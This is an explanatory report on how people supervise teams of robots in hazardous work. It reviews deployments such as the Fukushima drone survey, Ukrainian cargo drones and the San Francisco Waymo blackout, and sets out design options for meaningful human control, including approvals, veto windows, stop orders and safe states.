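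The operators still could not always explain what the robots did. One operator thought the robots had chosen routes that would leave too little time to cover the course, and was surprised when they covered it quickly. A result like this is a reason to trust the robots on similar courses, but the operator still does not know why they chose those routes and so has little idea of where they would fail.

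People who have seen robots fail may demand much more of them. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* reports interviews in which one participant wanted trials before trusting a robot. Another rejected any electronic system that failed even 1% of the time. That standard would rule out most of the robots described so far, although the alternative may be to send people into the mine.

The evidence on over-reliance is less direct. *Identification of Haptic Based Guiding Using Hard Reins* describes an earlier firefighting game in which players depended more and more on simulated robots as shifting winds spread the fire. Relying more on robots is reasonable if they are doing better than people would. But a robot's past success is a poorer guide to its performance when conditions change, so the players may have come to rely on the robots more as their reasons for doing so weakened.

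### Judging a swarm by how it moves

People may also form opinions of a swarm from behaviour that has little to do with how well it works. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026) showed 90 people simulations of ten small robots searching for a hidden target area. A robot that found the target could spend up to 16 seconds sending its neighbours the location while it kept exploring, and then went there itself. The researchers varied how long the robots shared the location, how fast they moved and how far apart they stayed. Participants rated how warm (friendly and cooperative) and how competent each team seemed, and how much they would like it as a team.

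People rated robot teams as warmer when the robots shared information for longer, and as more competent when they spread out more. Speed affected neither rating, though it changed how soon the robots finished. Perceived competence and warmth predicted people's preferences far better than finishing time did, with effects of 0.92 and 0.74 on a common scale, compared with 0.12.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The same person gave all three ratings right after watching a team, so a good overall impression would have raised them together, whereas the simulator recorded the finishing time. The observers also had nothing at stake.

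In a second experiment, 16 people each steered one robot in the swarm. They broadly agreed with the observers about which teams seemed warm and competent, but scored the observers' highest-rated teams lower and their lowest-rated teams higher. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to taking part. Some of it could be chance, because teams chosen for extreme ratings usually get less extreme ones the next time.

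The researchers did not measure whether these impressions affect when people intervene. If they do, a supervisor might leave a well-spaced swarm alone even though it is searching slowly, or interrupt a crowded one that is about to finish. A display of how much ground the robots have covered would give the supervisor a better basis for deciding whether to intervene.

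## What has happened when such teams were used for real work?

Robots that do real work in hazardous places still mostly operate one at a time, with at least one person controlling each. The main exceptions are fleets of driverless vehicles that follow roads, such as mine trucks. In Ukraine, at least one battalion uses group control for cargo drones on the front line, and the United States is paying companies to develop it for mixed fleets. One of the best-documented failures happened in a city, when a power cut affected hundreds of driverless taxis at once.

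These cases range from daily operations to a contest with no published results:

| Case | Status | Robots | People | What the machines decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor survey at Fukushima, March 2026 | Real work, 11 days | 6 drones, one flying at a time | Remote pilots | Little, as people flew them remotely |
| Inspections at Sellafield, 2021–2026 | Trials, becoming routine | 1 walking robot at a time | A team of operators in a 2025 trial | How to keep its balance and place its feet |
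| Nuclear inspection exercise in Quebec, 2025 | Trial | 2 ground robots, used in turn | Operator at one base station | Mapping and some steering |
| Ore haulage at Roy Hill, Australia, 2026 | Routine | 78 trucks | No drivers on board | Driving |
| Cargo flights in Ukraine, November 2026 | Front-line use | Not stated | Not stated | Routes, until the final minutes |
| US orchestrator programme, 2026 | Contest, no results yet | Mixed fleet, size not stated | One operator (the aim) | How to carry out a spoken or written order |
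| Taxis in San Francisco, December 2025 | Routine | 829 cars in the affected area | About 70 remote assistants worldwide two months later | All driving, with occasional requests for advice |

### Nuclear sites

In March 2026, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) flew drones inside the containment vessel of Unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi, one of the reactors that melted down in 2011. The only way in was a pipe about 14 centimetres wide. According to TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026), each drone measured 13 by 12 by 4 centimetres and weighed 95 grams. Workers loaded six into a sealed box outside the vessel. A small crawler then carried two at a time through the pipe, along with a landing pad and a radio relay. The crew made 21 flights in 11 days without a crash.

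Remote pilots flew the six drones one at a time, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole*. The drones did not coordinate with each other, but having six gave the crew two spares and a choice between horizontal and vertical cameras.

Radio reception limited the survey more than the drones' flying ability did. The signal was too weak on the far side of the vessel, so the pilots skipped that area. TEPCO suspects that water in the vessel absorbed the signal. Near the centre, pilots climbed as high as reception allowed, and TEPCO estimates that one drone briefly entered the bottom of the reactor itself. In August, TEPCO announced a second survey with essentially the same equipment and no added autonomy, but with better radios that should also let the pilots reach places they had missed.

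Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, has spent several years testing a four-legged robot. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* lists a three-day trial in 2021, a first deployment in a highly radioactive area in 2023–24 and remote operation from outside the site in 2025. The company now plans to move such robots into routine work. Sellafield Ltd reported at the time that a team of operators controlled a single robot in the 2025 trial. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* (2026) describes a further trial in which one robot wiped surfaces to test them for contamination.

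Mixed robot teams for nuclear work have so far been used mainly in trials. World Nuclear News' *SMuRFs to help in nuclear decommissioning* describes a British trial in which different kinds of robots worked together to build a 3D model of a test site. A person piloted the team's drone, and Daniel Mitchell, one of the developers, said that people would still have to oversee and direct the fleet.

*ASAP-MO* (Vannini, Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise in Quebec more fully, with bright lamps standing in for radiation sources. The operator first drove a 500-kilogram vehicle around a building to map the outside and find an entrance. A 65-kilogram tracked robot with an arm then received the map by radio. The operator had to enter the robot's approximate position before it could continue mapping indoors. So one base station controlled both robots, but mostly one after the other.

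Switching between the two robots added work because the operator had to know both and check every setting before taking control of the other one. The first network's radio signal could not get through the walls. A lower-frequency replacement worked, but it had too little capacity for raw images and 3D maps, so the team sent a copy of each robot's screen instead.

The map could also mislead the operator. In one case, the camera detected a lamp on the ground, but the laser scanner scanned above it, so the software could not place the reading and the map showed no radiation there. Someone who relied on the map during a real inspection might have sent a worker to that spot.

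### Mines, disasters and wildfires

The largest fleet in routine use among these cases is in mining. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material. The mine's owner and the technology supplier provided the figure, but it is very unlikely that a fleet would move that much in a demonstration.

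The trucks all do the same job, on roads that the mining company plans and controls. A rescue team in a collapsed mine has robots that do different jobs, and it can't plan the routes or decide who uses them. Even in ordinary mining, getting different machines to work together is still difficult. Autonomous trucks, drills and drones are spreading quickly, but *Breaking down silos* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes coordination between them as a possible next frontier.

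The most detailed evidence on coordinated robot teams in disaster searches still comes from competitions such as the Subterranean Challenge. Robots have gone into real ruins, but usually under direct remote control.

The U.S. Navy's *Autonomous Ground Vehicles for Steep Terrain Wildfire Logistics Prize Challenge* (2026) offered $85,100 for ground vehicles to support firefighting crews on steep terrain and accepted entries from March to June. The contest focused on supplies, safety and crew operations rather than fire detection. Its announcement describes what robots might do and is not evidence that any vehicle has helped at a real wildfire.

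### Cargo drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry announced in November 2026 that soldiers were using group control to deliver cargo at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that works as follows:

1. The operator marks an area on a map.
2. Software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide.
3. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite positioning, which an enemy can jam.
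4. The operator takes manual control for the final minutes, switching between drones with one click.

This is supervisory control for most of the flight and teleoperation at the end, when the drone is close to the ground and the soldiers waiting for it.

The ministry reports that the "Da Vinci Wolves" battalion doubled its number of deliveries within a month. This result is more useful than a successful demonstration because the battalion was doing real work under enemy interference. But the ministry does not give the number of deliveries, drones, operators or losses, so the doubling does not show how many drones one person supervised. The ministry also does not rule out other causes of the increase, such as better weather or a larger supply of drones.

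The manual phase limits how close together drones can arrive. Suppose it takes three minutes per drone and five drones arrive one minute apart. The operator starts on the fifth drone 12 minutes after the first one arrives, so the fifth waits eight minutes, using up its battery and exposed to enemy fire. Launching the drones three minutes apart would remove the queue, unless wind or a detour bunched them together.

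The ministry also calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, which is an overstatement. Flying without satellite positioning protects them from one kind of jamming, but the ministry attributes part of their resistance to secure communications, and manual control at the end requires a working link.

### The American orchestrator programme

The US military is trying to move away from controlling drones one by one. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that each drone needed constant direction from at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. Earlier Pentagon events with groups of robots were fairly simple. One used about a dozen boats in basic manoeuvres and another used choreographed movements, according to Defense One (2026). DARPA's OFFSET trials had gone much further by 2021, but they were field experiments with trained crews, which are very different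 from ordinary use.

The new programme is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to sit between a commander and a fleet of different machines. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group on 13 January 2026. The prizes total up to $100 million (DIU, 2026). Companies must complete a series of increasingly difficult stages, and drop out if they fail one.

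The software should accept spoken, written or touch commands and turn them into instructions for any type of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wants commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus. He also said the person must always understand what the system is doing and why. A commander could give a clear order and still not know which vehicles were carrying it out, but the release does not explain how the judges will measure that understanding.

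In November, the US defence department, now called the Department of War, announced progress on software meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet of drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes a Navy SEAL involved in the work, who said the software would reduce operators' workload. The department will publish the contest's results only when the contest ends. At the time of the announcement, there were no public figures for the number of vehicles, the success rate or the workload.

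### Two accidents with drone boats

The US Navy's 2025 trials of autonomous boats show what can go wrong when software from several suppliers has to work together. In July, one boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported in August. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, built the boats. A video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before riding up over the other, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

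A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error. The failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so this explanation relies on one anonymous source. It does not establish whether the second boat failed to detect the stalled one or detected it and failed to turn.

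After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the control software. The unit has not publicly blamed L3Harris for either accident. The case still points to a risk for the orchestrator programme, which aims to connect one piece of software to many kinds of vehicle. Each new type of vehicle adds a connection where two systems can have conflicting information about whether the vehicle should be moving.

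### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, though not a rescue team, ran into the queueing problem that limits how many robots people can supervise. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and traffic lights went out across a large area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to congestion. A Waymo director told city supervisors that more and more cars made these checks as the blackout continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

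*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to a state regulator, reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, an average of almost two per car. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to retrieve it. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Its summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but that number matches the count of stoppages, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

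The remaining cars did enough to disrupt emergency services:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | Staff call Waymo's emergency hotline to have the car moved |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area |
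| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher reports a Waymo car blocking the street to a second fire crew |
| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service, while staff ask again when help will reach the ambulance |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest volume of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient. The timing of the later reports shows that suspending a service does not immediately clear the streets, because stalled cars still need help.

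Emergency dispatchers seeking help for stalled cars also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

### Why the remote assistants fell behind

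Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in the following February about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, a far higher ratio than in any of the robot trials. One person can cover so many cars because the assistants answer questions rather than watch or drive the cars. The car can accept or reject their advice.

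This works as long as cars need help at different times. If all 829 cars in the outage had asked at once, with 70 assistants free and each answer taking 30 seconds, the last cars would have waited five and a half minutes. The actual times are not public, and the assistants also had cars in other cities to help. Many of the San Francisco cars would soon have asked again, since the 829 cars made 7,000 crossings at dark signals, an average of more than eight per car.

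Some stopped taxis also blocked other taxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if each assistant handles one car without considering the others. The same thing could happen to search robots in a tunnel.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Each car was following a cautious rule that was safe for a small fleet but caused congestion in a large one. Waymo says it introduced these confirmation checks early on and that they had worked during smaller outages.

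During a regional outage, Waymo can now send a single order telling its whole fleet what has happened, so that cars do not have to request help at each dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue of requests far more than hiring a few extra assistants would. But a mistake in such an order reaches every car at once, with fewer individual checks to catch it.

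### Risks to people beside the robots

Using robots in hazardous places does not keep everyone out of danger. At Fukushima, workers still had to load and handle the drones near the reactor. TEPCO limited the work to two drones a day because of radiation exposure, and used a crawler that moved through the pipe by itself to keep people farther away.

The robots themselves are also a hazard. A 500-kilogram ground vehicle or a speedboat can do far more harm in a collision than a 95-gram drone. Falling drones endanger anyone underneath, a risk that crews at OFFSET's launch areas faced. Accidents are harder to avoid in a larger group because a worker may step away from one machine into the path of another.

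A stationary robot can be especially misleading because it may look switched off when it is planning a route, waiting for a teammate to pass or trying to regain its radio link. If the link returns while someone is changing its battery, the robot may carry on with its last order. The captain towing the Navy's drone boat faced this kind of danger, since a vessel under tow should not accelerate on its own. A stop switch protects a worker only if no remote command can restart the robot while the worker is within reach.

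The worker also needs to know who is in command. SFMTA describes the procedure San Francisco's firefighters follow when a driverless car is in their way. They first try hand signals. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. A remote employee may then try to move the car or hand control to the firefighters. Within a few minutes, control could pass from the car's software to a remote employee and then to a firefighter, and three cars in the same street could each be at a different stage.

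Mixed teams make such confusion more likely. In Vannini and colleagues' exercise, the operator had to check the settings whenever control moved to the other robot. If an operator makes a mistake in this check, a command meant for a robot in an empty corridor may instead move a robot that a colleague is repairing.

### Successes are easier to find than failures

Companies and armed forces have good reasons to publicise what works. In February 2026, Scout AI (2026) released a video in which its software directed a ground vehicle and several drones from a commander's instructions. The company said it used real hardware, without a script or manual control. A video of one successful run does not show how many attempts failed, so it cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

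The Navy's boat programme shows the same imbalance. In April 2025, the unit that buys the boats announced on LinkedIn that a software demonstration had succeeded and called it a major step forward. The public learned of the July collision when Reuters obtained videos of it.

The San Francisco case is better documented because it happened on public streets, where residents and emergency crews saw and reported it. Even there, SFMTA could not see where each stoppage occurred or how long it lasted, because Waymo claims those details are confidential. The city's count of 42 incidents is also too low, because its staff put the emergency ahead of record-keeping. An accident on a closed military range has far fewer outside witnesses, and an enemy could learn from a full account of what went wrong.

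## What would make human oversight of many robots meaningful?

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had staff on duty to answer its cars' questions, but the questions came faster than the staff could answer. Oversight needs more than people assigned to it. It needs what is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that writers who agree on the need for human control often disagree about what makes it meaningful.

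### Tracking and tracing

Much of the later work builds on two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The paper begins with how a person's presence can fall short. The person may be able to influence only unimportant parts of the process. They may lack the information or time to judge, like someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on, or they may misunderstand what the machine can do.

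The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. A good record is not enough to meet this condition, which also covers what the system would do if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

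The reasons a system responds to can be those of someone other than its operator. A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit even when its passenger is in a hurry is responding to the reasons of the people who made the traffic laws. The reasons can also be bad, since a criminal can have a robot team fully under control.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without bad intentions. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine.

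### A swarm that reallocates its own tasks

Suppose twelve robots are searching a collapsed school. The incident commander has given the gym priority because a teacher heard voices there. A robot on its way to the gym breaks down, and the others redistribute its tasks without human approval.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, distinguishes tracking facts from tracking reasons. To track the facts, the new allocation must account for the broken robot and the corridors still open. To track the reasons, it must keep the gym's priority but drop it if the commander learns that everyone there got out.

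CSIRO's auction could respond to regions that the operator had marked, but a policy trained only to finish all the tasks quickly could not. If the commander had prioritised the gym, such a policy might still send a robot there because the gym was close, and the log would look as if the robots had followed the commander's wishes. Engineers can check this by replaying the situation in simulation with the priority moved to the library. If the robots still go to the gym, they were responding to distance.

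Tracing requires somebody to know how the robots divide the work, what they do when one fails and where the method gives poor results, and to accept responsibility for letting them do it. That person does not need to know about each reassignment. A learned policy makes it likely that nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Its developer may know that the training included no smoke, but consider it the fire service's job to decide where to use the robots. The incident commander may accept that job but believe that the developer tested the robots in smoke.

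### Why nobody can approve every decision

Having a person approve each action does not work for a large team, although it seems the safest way to meet both conditions. Suppose 100 robots each make one consequential decision every ten minutes, such as whether to mark a room as searched. Ten decisions would arrive every minute. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would occupy five people without a pause, and one person working alone would have six seconds per decision.

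Five reviewers would also have no spare time to clear a backlog. If decisions arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 18 seconds with six reviewers and 5 seconds with seven. Better screens would help, but even at the 15 seconds Team CoSTAR's designers aimed for when an operator checks an object report, the work would still occupy two and a half people. A reassignment may take longer to judge than a picture, because the reviewer has to know what the other robots are doing.

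Someone with six seconds per decision will probably approve almost everything. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person does not guarantee effective supervision of a system that works far faster than people can. Requiring approval for every decision would also slow the robots down, and those beyond radio range could not request it.

### Limits set before the mission

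The commander can make some decisions in advance by limiting the robots' area, time and tasks. For example, the robots might search only the east wing, return after an hour and never move rubble. Each robot can check these limits on board, so the limits protect people even when the radio fails and require none of the supervisor's attention during the mission.

Limits can also apply to the robots' surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A rescue service could likewise keep its crews out of the part of a building where heavy robots are working.

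Meaningful oversight depends partly on who writes the limits. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) compares two American air-defence systems. For the ship-based Aegis system, commanders write rules for each mission. Patriot operators choose from modes that the system's designers programmed, so Patriot reflects the designers' intentions more than the commander's. Verbruggen sees the same problem in swarm "playbooks", the menus of ready-made tactics that commanders will probably use most.

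Limits fail when conditions change unexpectedly. A robot may hear a survivor just outside its area, or a position error may take it across the boundary unnoticed. A written limit can also have nothing to enforce it. In July 2023, a light-show company flew 500 small drones over Melbourne's harbour and lost 427 of them in the water. Each drone flew its own pre-programmed route, so they were not strictly a swarm. They met winds more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 8 metres per second.

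The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) explains that the control software for a drone show worked out the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speed. The software displayed the wind speed in a corner of the screen but gave no alert when it passed the limit. The crew did not know about the display. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show at the limit if they had noticed the display.

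### Approvals, vetoes and grouped decisions

A team can require human approval for only a few kinds of decision. Longo would leave searching, mapping and hazard detection to the swarm, while people keep the authority to judge rescue priorities, risks to responders, uses that affect privacy and exceptional cases. If one decision in 20 needs approval, the 100 robots together send one request every two minutes, and answering them takes a quarter of one person's time.

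The weak point in letting a robot choose which decisions to refer to a human is that it may choose wrongly. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe a robot that passes morally sensitive decisions to its operator and makes the rest itself. They plan to predict sensitivity from features such as the number of victims, the duration of the fire and the risk of collapse. If the robot wrongly classes a decision as routine, it does not pass it on, and the operator has to notice the mistake while watching the 19 in 20 decisions that the robot makes itself. Verbruggen warns that supervisors with little to do get bored, and that someone who suddenly has to step in needs time to work out what is going on.

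With a veto window, a robot announces what it will do, waits, and goes ahead unless someone objects. This keeps the work moving when the supervisor is busy. The Pakistani think tank IPRI (2025) describes a window of up to 30 seconds for military swarms and adds that complex environments may need longer ones. With ten decisions a minute, a 30-second window means that about five are open at any time, and a lone supervisor has only six seconds for each. If the supervisor can't keep up, the robots act without a check, whereas they would have to wait if each decision needed approval.

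A lost link has the same effect, because a robot that receives no objection may be out of range. Designers can require confirmation that the announcement reached the supervisor's screen, though this does not show that anyone read it. Some actions, such as leaving a room with a collapsing ceiling, cannot wait 30 seconds.

Grouping combines many small decisions into one. If the software presents ten assignments as one plan, the supervisor receives one plan per minute. Reviewing each plan in 30 seconds would take up half the supervisor's time. But if each assignment after the first adds five seconds to the review, a plan takes 75 seconds and one person again falls behind. A supervisor reviewing a whole plan can also see problems that separate approvals would obscure, such as a wing with no robots in it, but may miss a single bad assignment among nine sensible ones.

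A plan that looks sound may also become unsound once the robots set off. *HECTOR* (2026) points out that no universal measure reliably predicts this, and that many existing tools show the operator only static displays or finished plans. Supervisors need a way to reopen a plan they have already approved.

### More supervisors, or autonomy that adapts

Five supervisors with 20 robots each would be working at full capacity if they had to approve every action. Dividing authority therefore works better when fewer actions need approval. Supervisors can each take part of the site, or one can set priorities while another watches only for danger. The second arrangement protects the person watching for danger from pressure to finish the job.

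Dividing authority by area can fail at the boundary, where each supervisor may think the other is watching a robot. OFFSET's second commander found shared command more demanding for a similar reason. Two people can also give conflicting orders. A sensible rule would let any supervisor stop the robots but only one named person restart them.

A second person does not help much if the first is too busy to call on them. The Melbourne crew had a copilot, but clients, managers and support staff kept interrupting the pilot with matters the copilot would normally have handled. The company now requires two approved pilots at every show, according to the ATSB. It has also restricted conversation with the crew just before launch and added several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

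Another approach is to shift tasks to the robots when the supervisor is overloaded. Software estimates the supervisor's workload from signals such as heart rate, brain activity and eye movements. This could keep a short busy period from overwhelming the supervisor, but the estimate may be wrong. During OFFSET's crowded launch, the software estimated a high physical workload although the commander was hardly moving. A system that acted on this estimate might have taken decisions away from the commander while they were clearing a traffic jam.

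Longo is also concerned that operators may not know why the level of autonomy changed, that they may lose practice in the difficult decisions the software takes over, that models based on typical operators may misread neurodivergent ones, and that an employer could use data collected for safety to judge staff. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) warns of moments during the handover between levels of autonomy when neither the person nor the machine has a full picture of the situation. At the least, the display should announce each change and the operator should be able to refuse it.

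### Stop orders and safe states

As a last resort, a supervisor needs to be able to stop the team. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) treats this as a separate kind of control from control built into the design. Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether this ability is always necessary. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists as an open question whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation.

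The Melbourne accident shows how little a stop order may achieve. Errors appeared on the screen within seconds of the launch, but the drones automatically moved out over the water. About a minute after the first errors, the pilot ordered them to hold position, but the order failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone that was still connected, but many could not hold position in the wind. Less than a minute after that, the control station began to lose contact with almost 400 drones.

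The other commands had drawbacks too. The drones could not detect obstacles, so bringing them all back at once would probably have caused many collisions. Landing would have put them in the harbour. Switching off the motors would have dropped them where they were. The copilot did this to one drone that was flying away.

A stop order therefore has to lead to a safe state, a condition in which the robot can remain without causing harm, and this differs between types of robot:

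| Robot | Danger of an immediate stop | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | It falls if the motors stop, and hovering drains the battery | Landed at a suitable site, with drones coming down one at a time |
| Walking robot | It may collapse onto someone if its joints lose power | Lying down with the motors off |
| Wheeled or tracked robot | It may block the only way out or roll down a slope | Clear of the passage with the brakes on |
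| Boat | Wind and current carry it away | Clear of traffic, anchored or holding its position |
| Robot acting as a radio relay | If it switches off, robots beyond it lose contact | Stationary with its radio on until the others are safe |

European machinery rules also distinguish stopping a machine from bringing it to a safe state. *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the agricultural machinery association CEMA, explains that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

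These states can conflict. A drone that serves as a relay should stay in the air for the sake of the radio link but land before its battery runs out. The order in which the robots stop therefore matters:

1. All robots stop accepting new tasks.
2. Robots close to people stop moving, unless stopping would endanger those people.
3. The others go to their safe states, and drones with the least battery land first.
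4. Each robot reports when it has reached its safe state. The supervisor's screen shows any robot that has not reported as still active.
5. Relays shut down last.

In a swarm, an order to abort should go directly to each robot and override its usual rules. Verbruggen cites researchers who think a mission may be hard to abort once a swarm behaves unexpectedly. Orders that work through the swarm's own rules can also backfire if they arrive before the robots have settled.

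A robot that is out of contact cannot receive orders, so designers can give each robot a permission that expires unless the base renews it. When the permission expires, the robot goes to its safe state by itself. A shorter permission stops the robot sooner but limits how far it can search. With a five-minute permission, a robot could go only two and a half minutes beyond the network before it had to turn back. With 13 minutes, the longest CERBERUS let its robots explore out of range in the final, a robot could continue for almost that long after someone had ordered it to stop.

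### Must someone be able to step in?

Longo argues that operators must be able to understand what the system is doing, contest it and override it, and that having a person in the loop is not enough. Understanding includes knowing how uncertain a reading is and whether the software measured a casualty's position or only predicted it. Contesting a decision means challenging the data or priorities behind it, and an override has to change what the robots do. Longo extends the right to contest decisions to the people the robots are searching for and to public bodies.

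The study comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for soldiers and rescue services. The study reviews earlier work and did not test operators, and Longo presents its design advice as working hypotheses. According to the study, people can also exercise control by setting the mission's purpose and boundaries and by reviewing what happened, so they need not direct every drone.

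Others think control before the mission can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Mark Roorda's argument that autonomous weapons can remain under control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, if commanders have followed a proper procedure for choosing targets, such as NATO's. In Roorda's view, a weapon that suits the situation acts as the commander intended, and the commander is responsible for using one that does not. Similarly, *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes directives that commanders write before they deploy an autonomous system. One expert interviewed by Verhagen and colleagues thought a robot's designer could provide meaningful control even if the operator did not.

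Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can be in control from a distance and ahead of time. They doubt that following a procedure guarantees control, because a commander may not understand a weapon system well enough to judge where it is safe to use. Before a launch, the commander would have to consider the weapon's accuracy, its operators' training and whether an enemy could take it over, among many other factors.

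A search-and-rescue case shows what each approach can do. Thirty robots are searching a collapsed apartment block. Drones estimate how badly people are hurt, and ground robots bring water and radios to the highest-priority casualties. One drone finds a man in the open with a clear pulse, and another finds a woman partly covered by debris but cannot read her pulse. The swarm is about to send all nearby ground robots to the man.

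Such failed readings are likely. Longo cites tests in which a drone's heart rate estimates had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and a third of recordings gave no usable result. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the readings.

A rule set before the mission could protect the woman. One existing protocol for drone triage has a separate violet category because it would be unethical to declare a person dead from a distance. The planners of this search could add a rule that a missing pulse reading must never lower someone's priority. The robots could follow both rules without a radio link, and the person who approved the rules would meet the tracing condition if they understood how often the readings fail.

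Then a neighbour tells the incident commander that a family lives in the basement, where no robot has detected anyone. If the planners did not foresee such a report, the robots have no rule for it, and only someone who can change their priorities during the search can act on it. That person also needs Longo's first condition. They may dismiss the neighbour's report if the screen shows the basement as "searched, no casualties", but they have a reason to send a robot if it shows that the sensors could not detect anyone through the floor.

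But a supervisor cannot override robots that are out of contact, or intervene usefully when ten other decisions arrive in the same minute. The case therefore counts against relying on either prior control or live supervision alone. Prior control is enough for hazards that planners can list and test, and it is the only kind that works without a link. It is not enough for deciding whom to help first, because some of the relevant facts emerge during the search. *GURU* proposes a similar division for groups of drones, in which people set the goals and limits, handle exceptions and authorise certain actions, while the drones make the urgent decisions themselves.

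### Telling real control from nominal control

An organisation can find out whether its supervisors have real control by planting errors in an exercise. The trainers might add 20 bad assignments to 400 ordinary ones without telling the supervisor which they are. Verhagen and colleagues propose two measures for a similar test:

hit rate = errors caught / all errors

true discovery rate = errors caught / all interventions

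A supervisor who intervenes 25 times and catches 15 of the 20 errors has a hit rate of 75% and a true discovery rate of 60%. Someone who approves everything has a hit rate of zero. Two of the five experts in the study considered the hit rate much more important, since an unnecessary intervention at least shows that the person is paying attention. But a supervisor who rejected all 420 assignments would have a perfect hit rate and would halt the rescue, so trainers need both figures. They also need to include enough errors, because a supervisor who catches all 20 could still miss up to about 14% in the long run, at the 95% confidence level.

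All five experts also thought that missing errors because of overload shows a lack of control. Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing operators afterwards to find out why they missed errors. More training may help someone who did not recognise a sensitive decision, but an operator who receives too many messages needs a different system. Verhagen and colleagues also suggest pausing the exercise to ask operators what the robots are doing and why, as Xu and colleagues did with their drone pilots. These proposals come from one discussion of about 90 minutes, and the study did not test them on operators.

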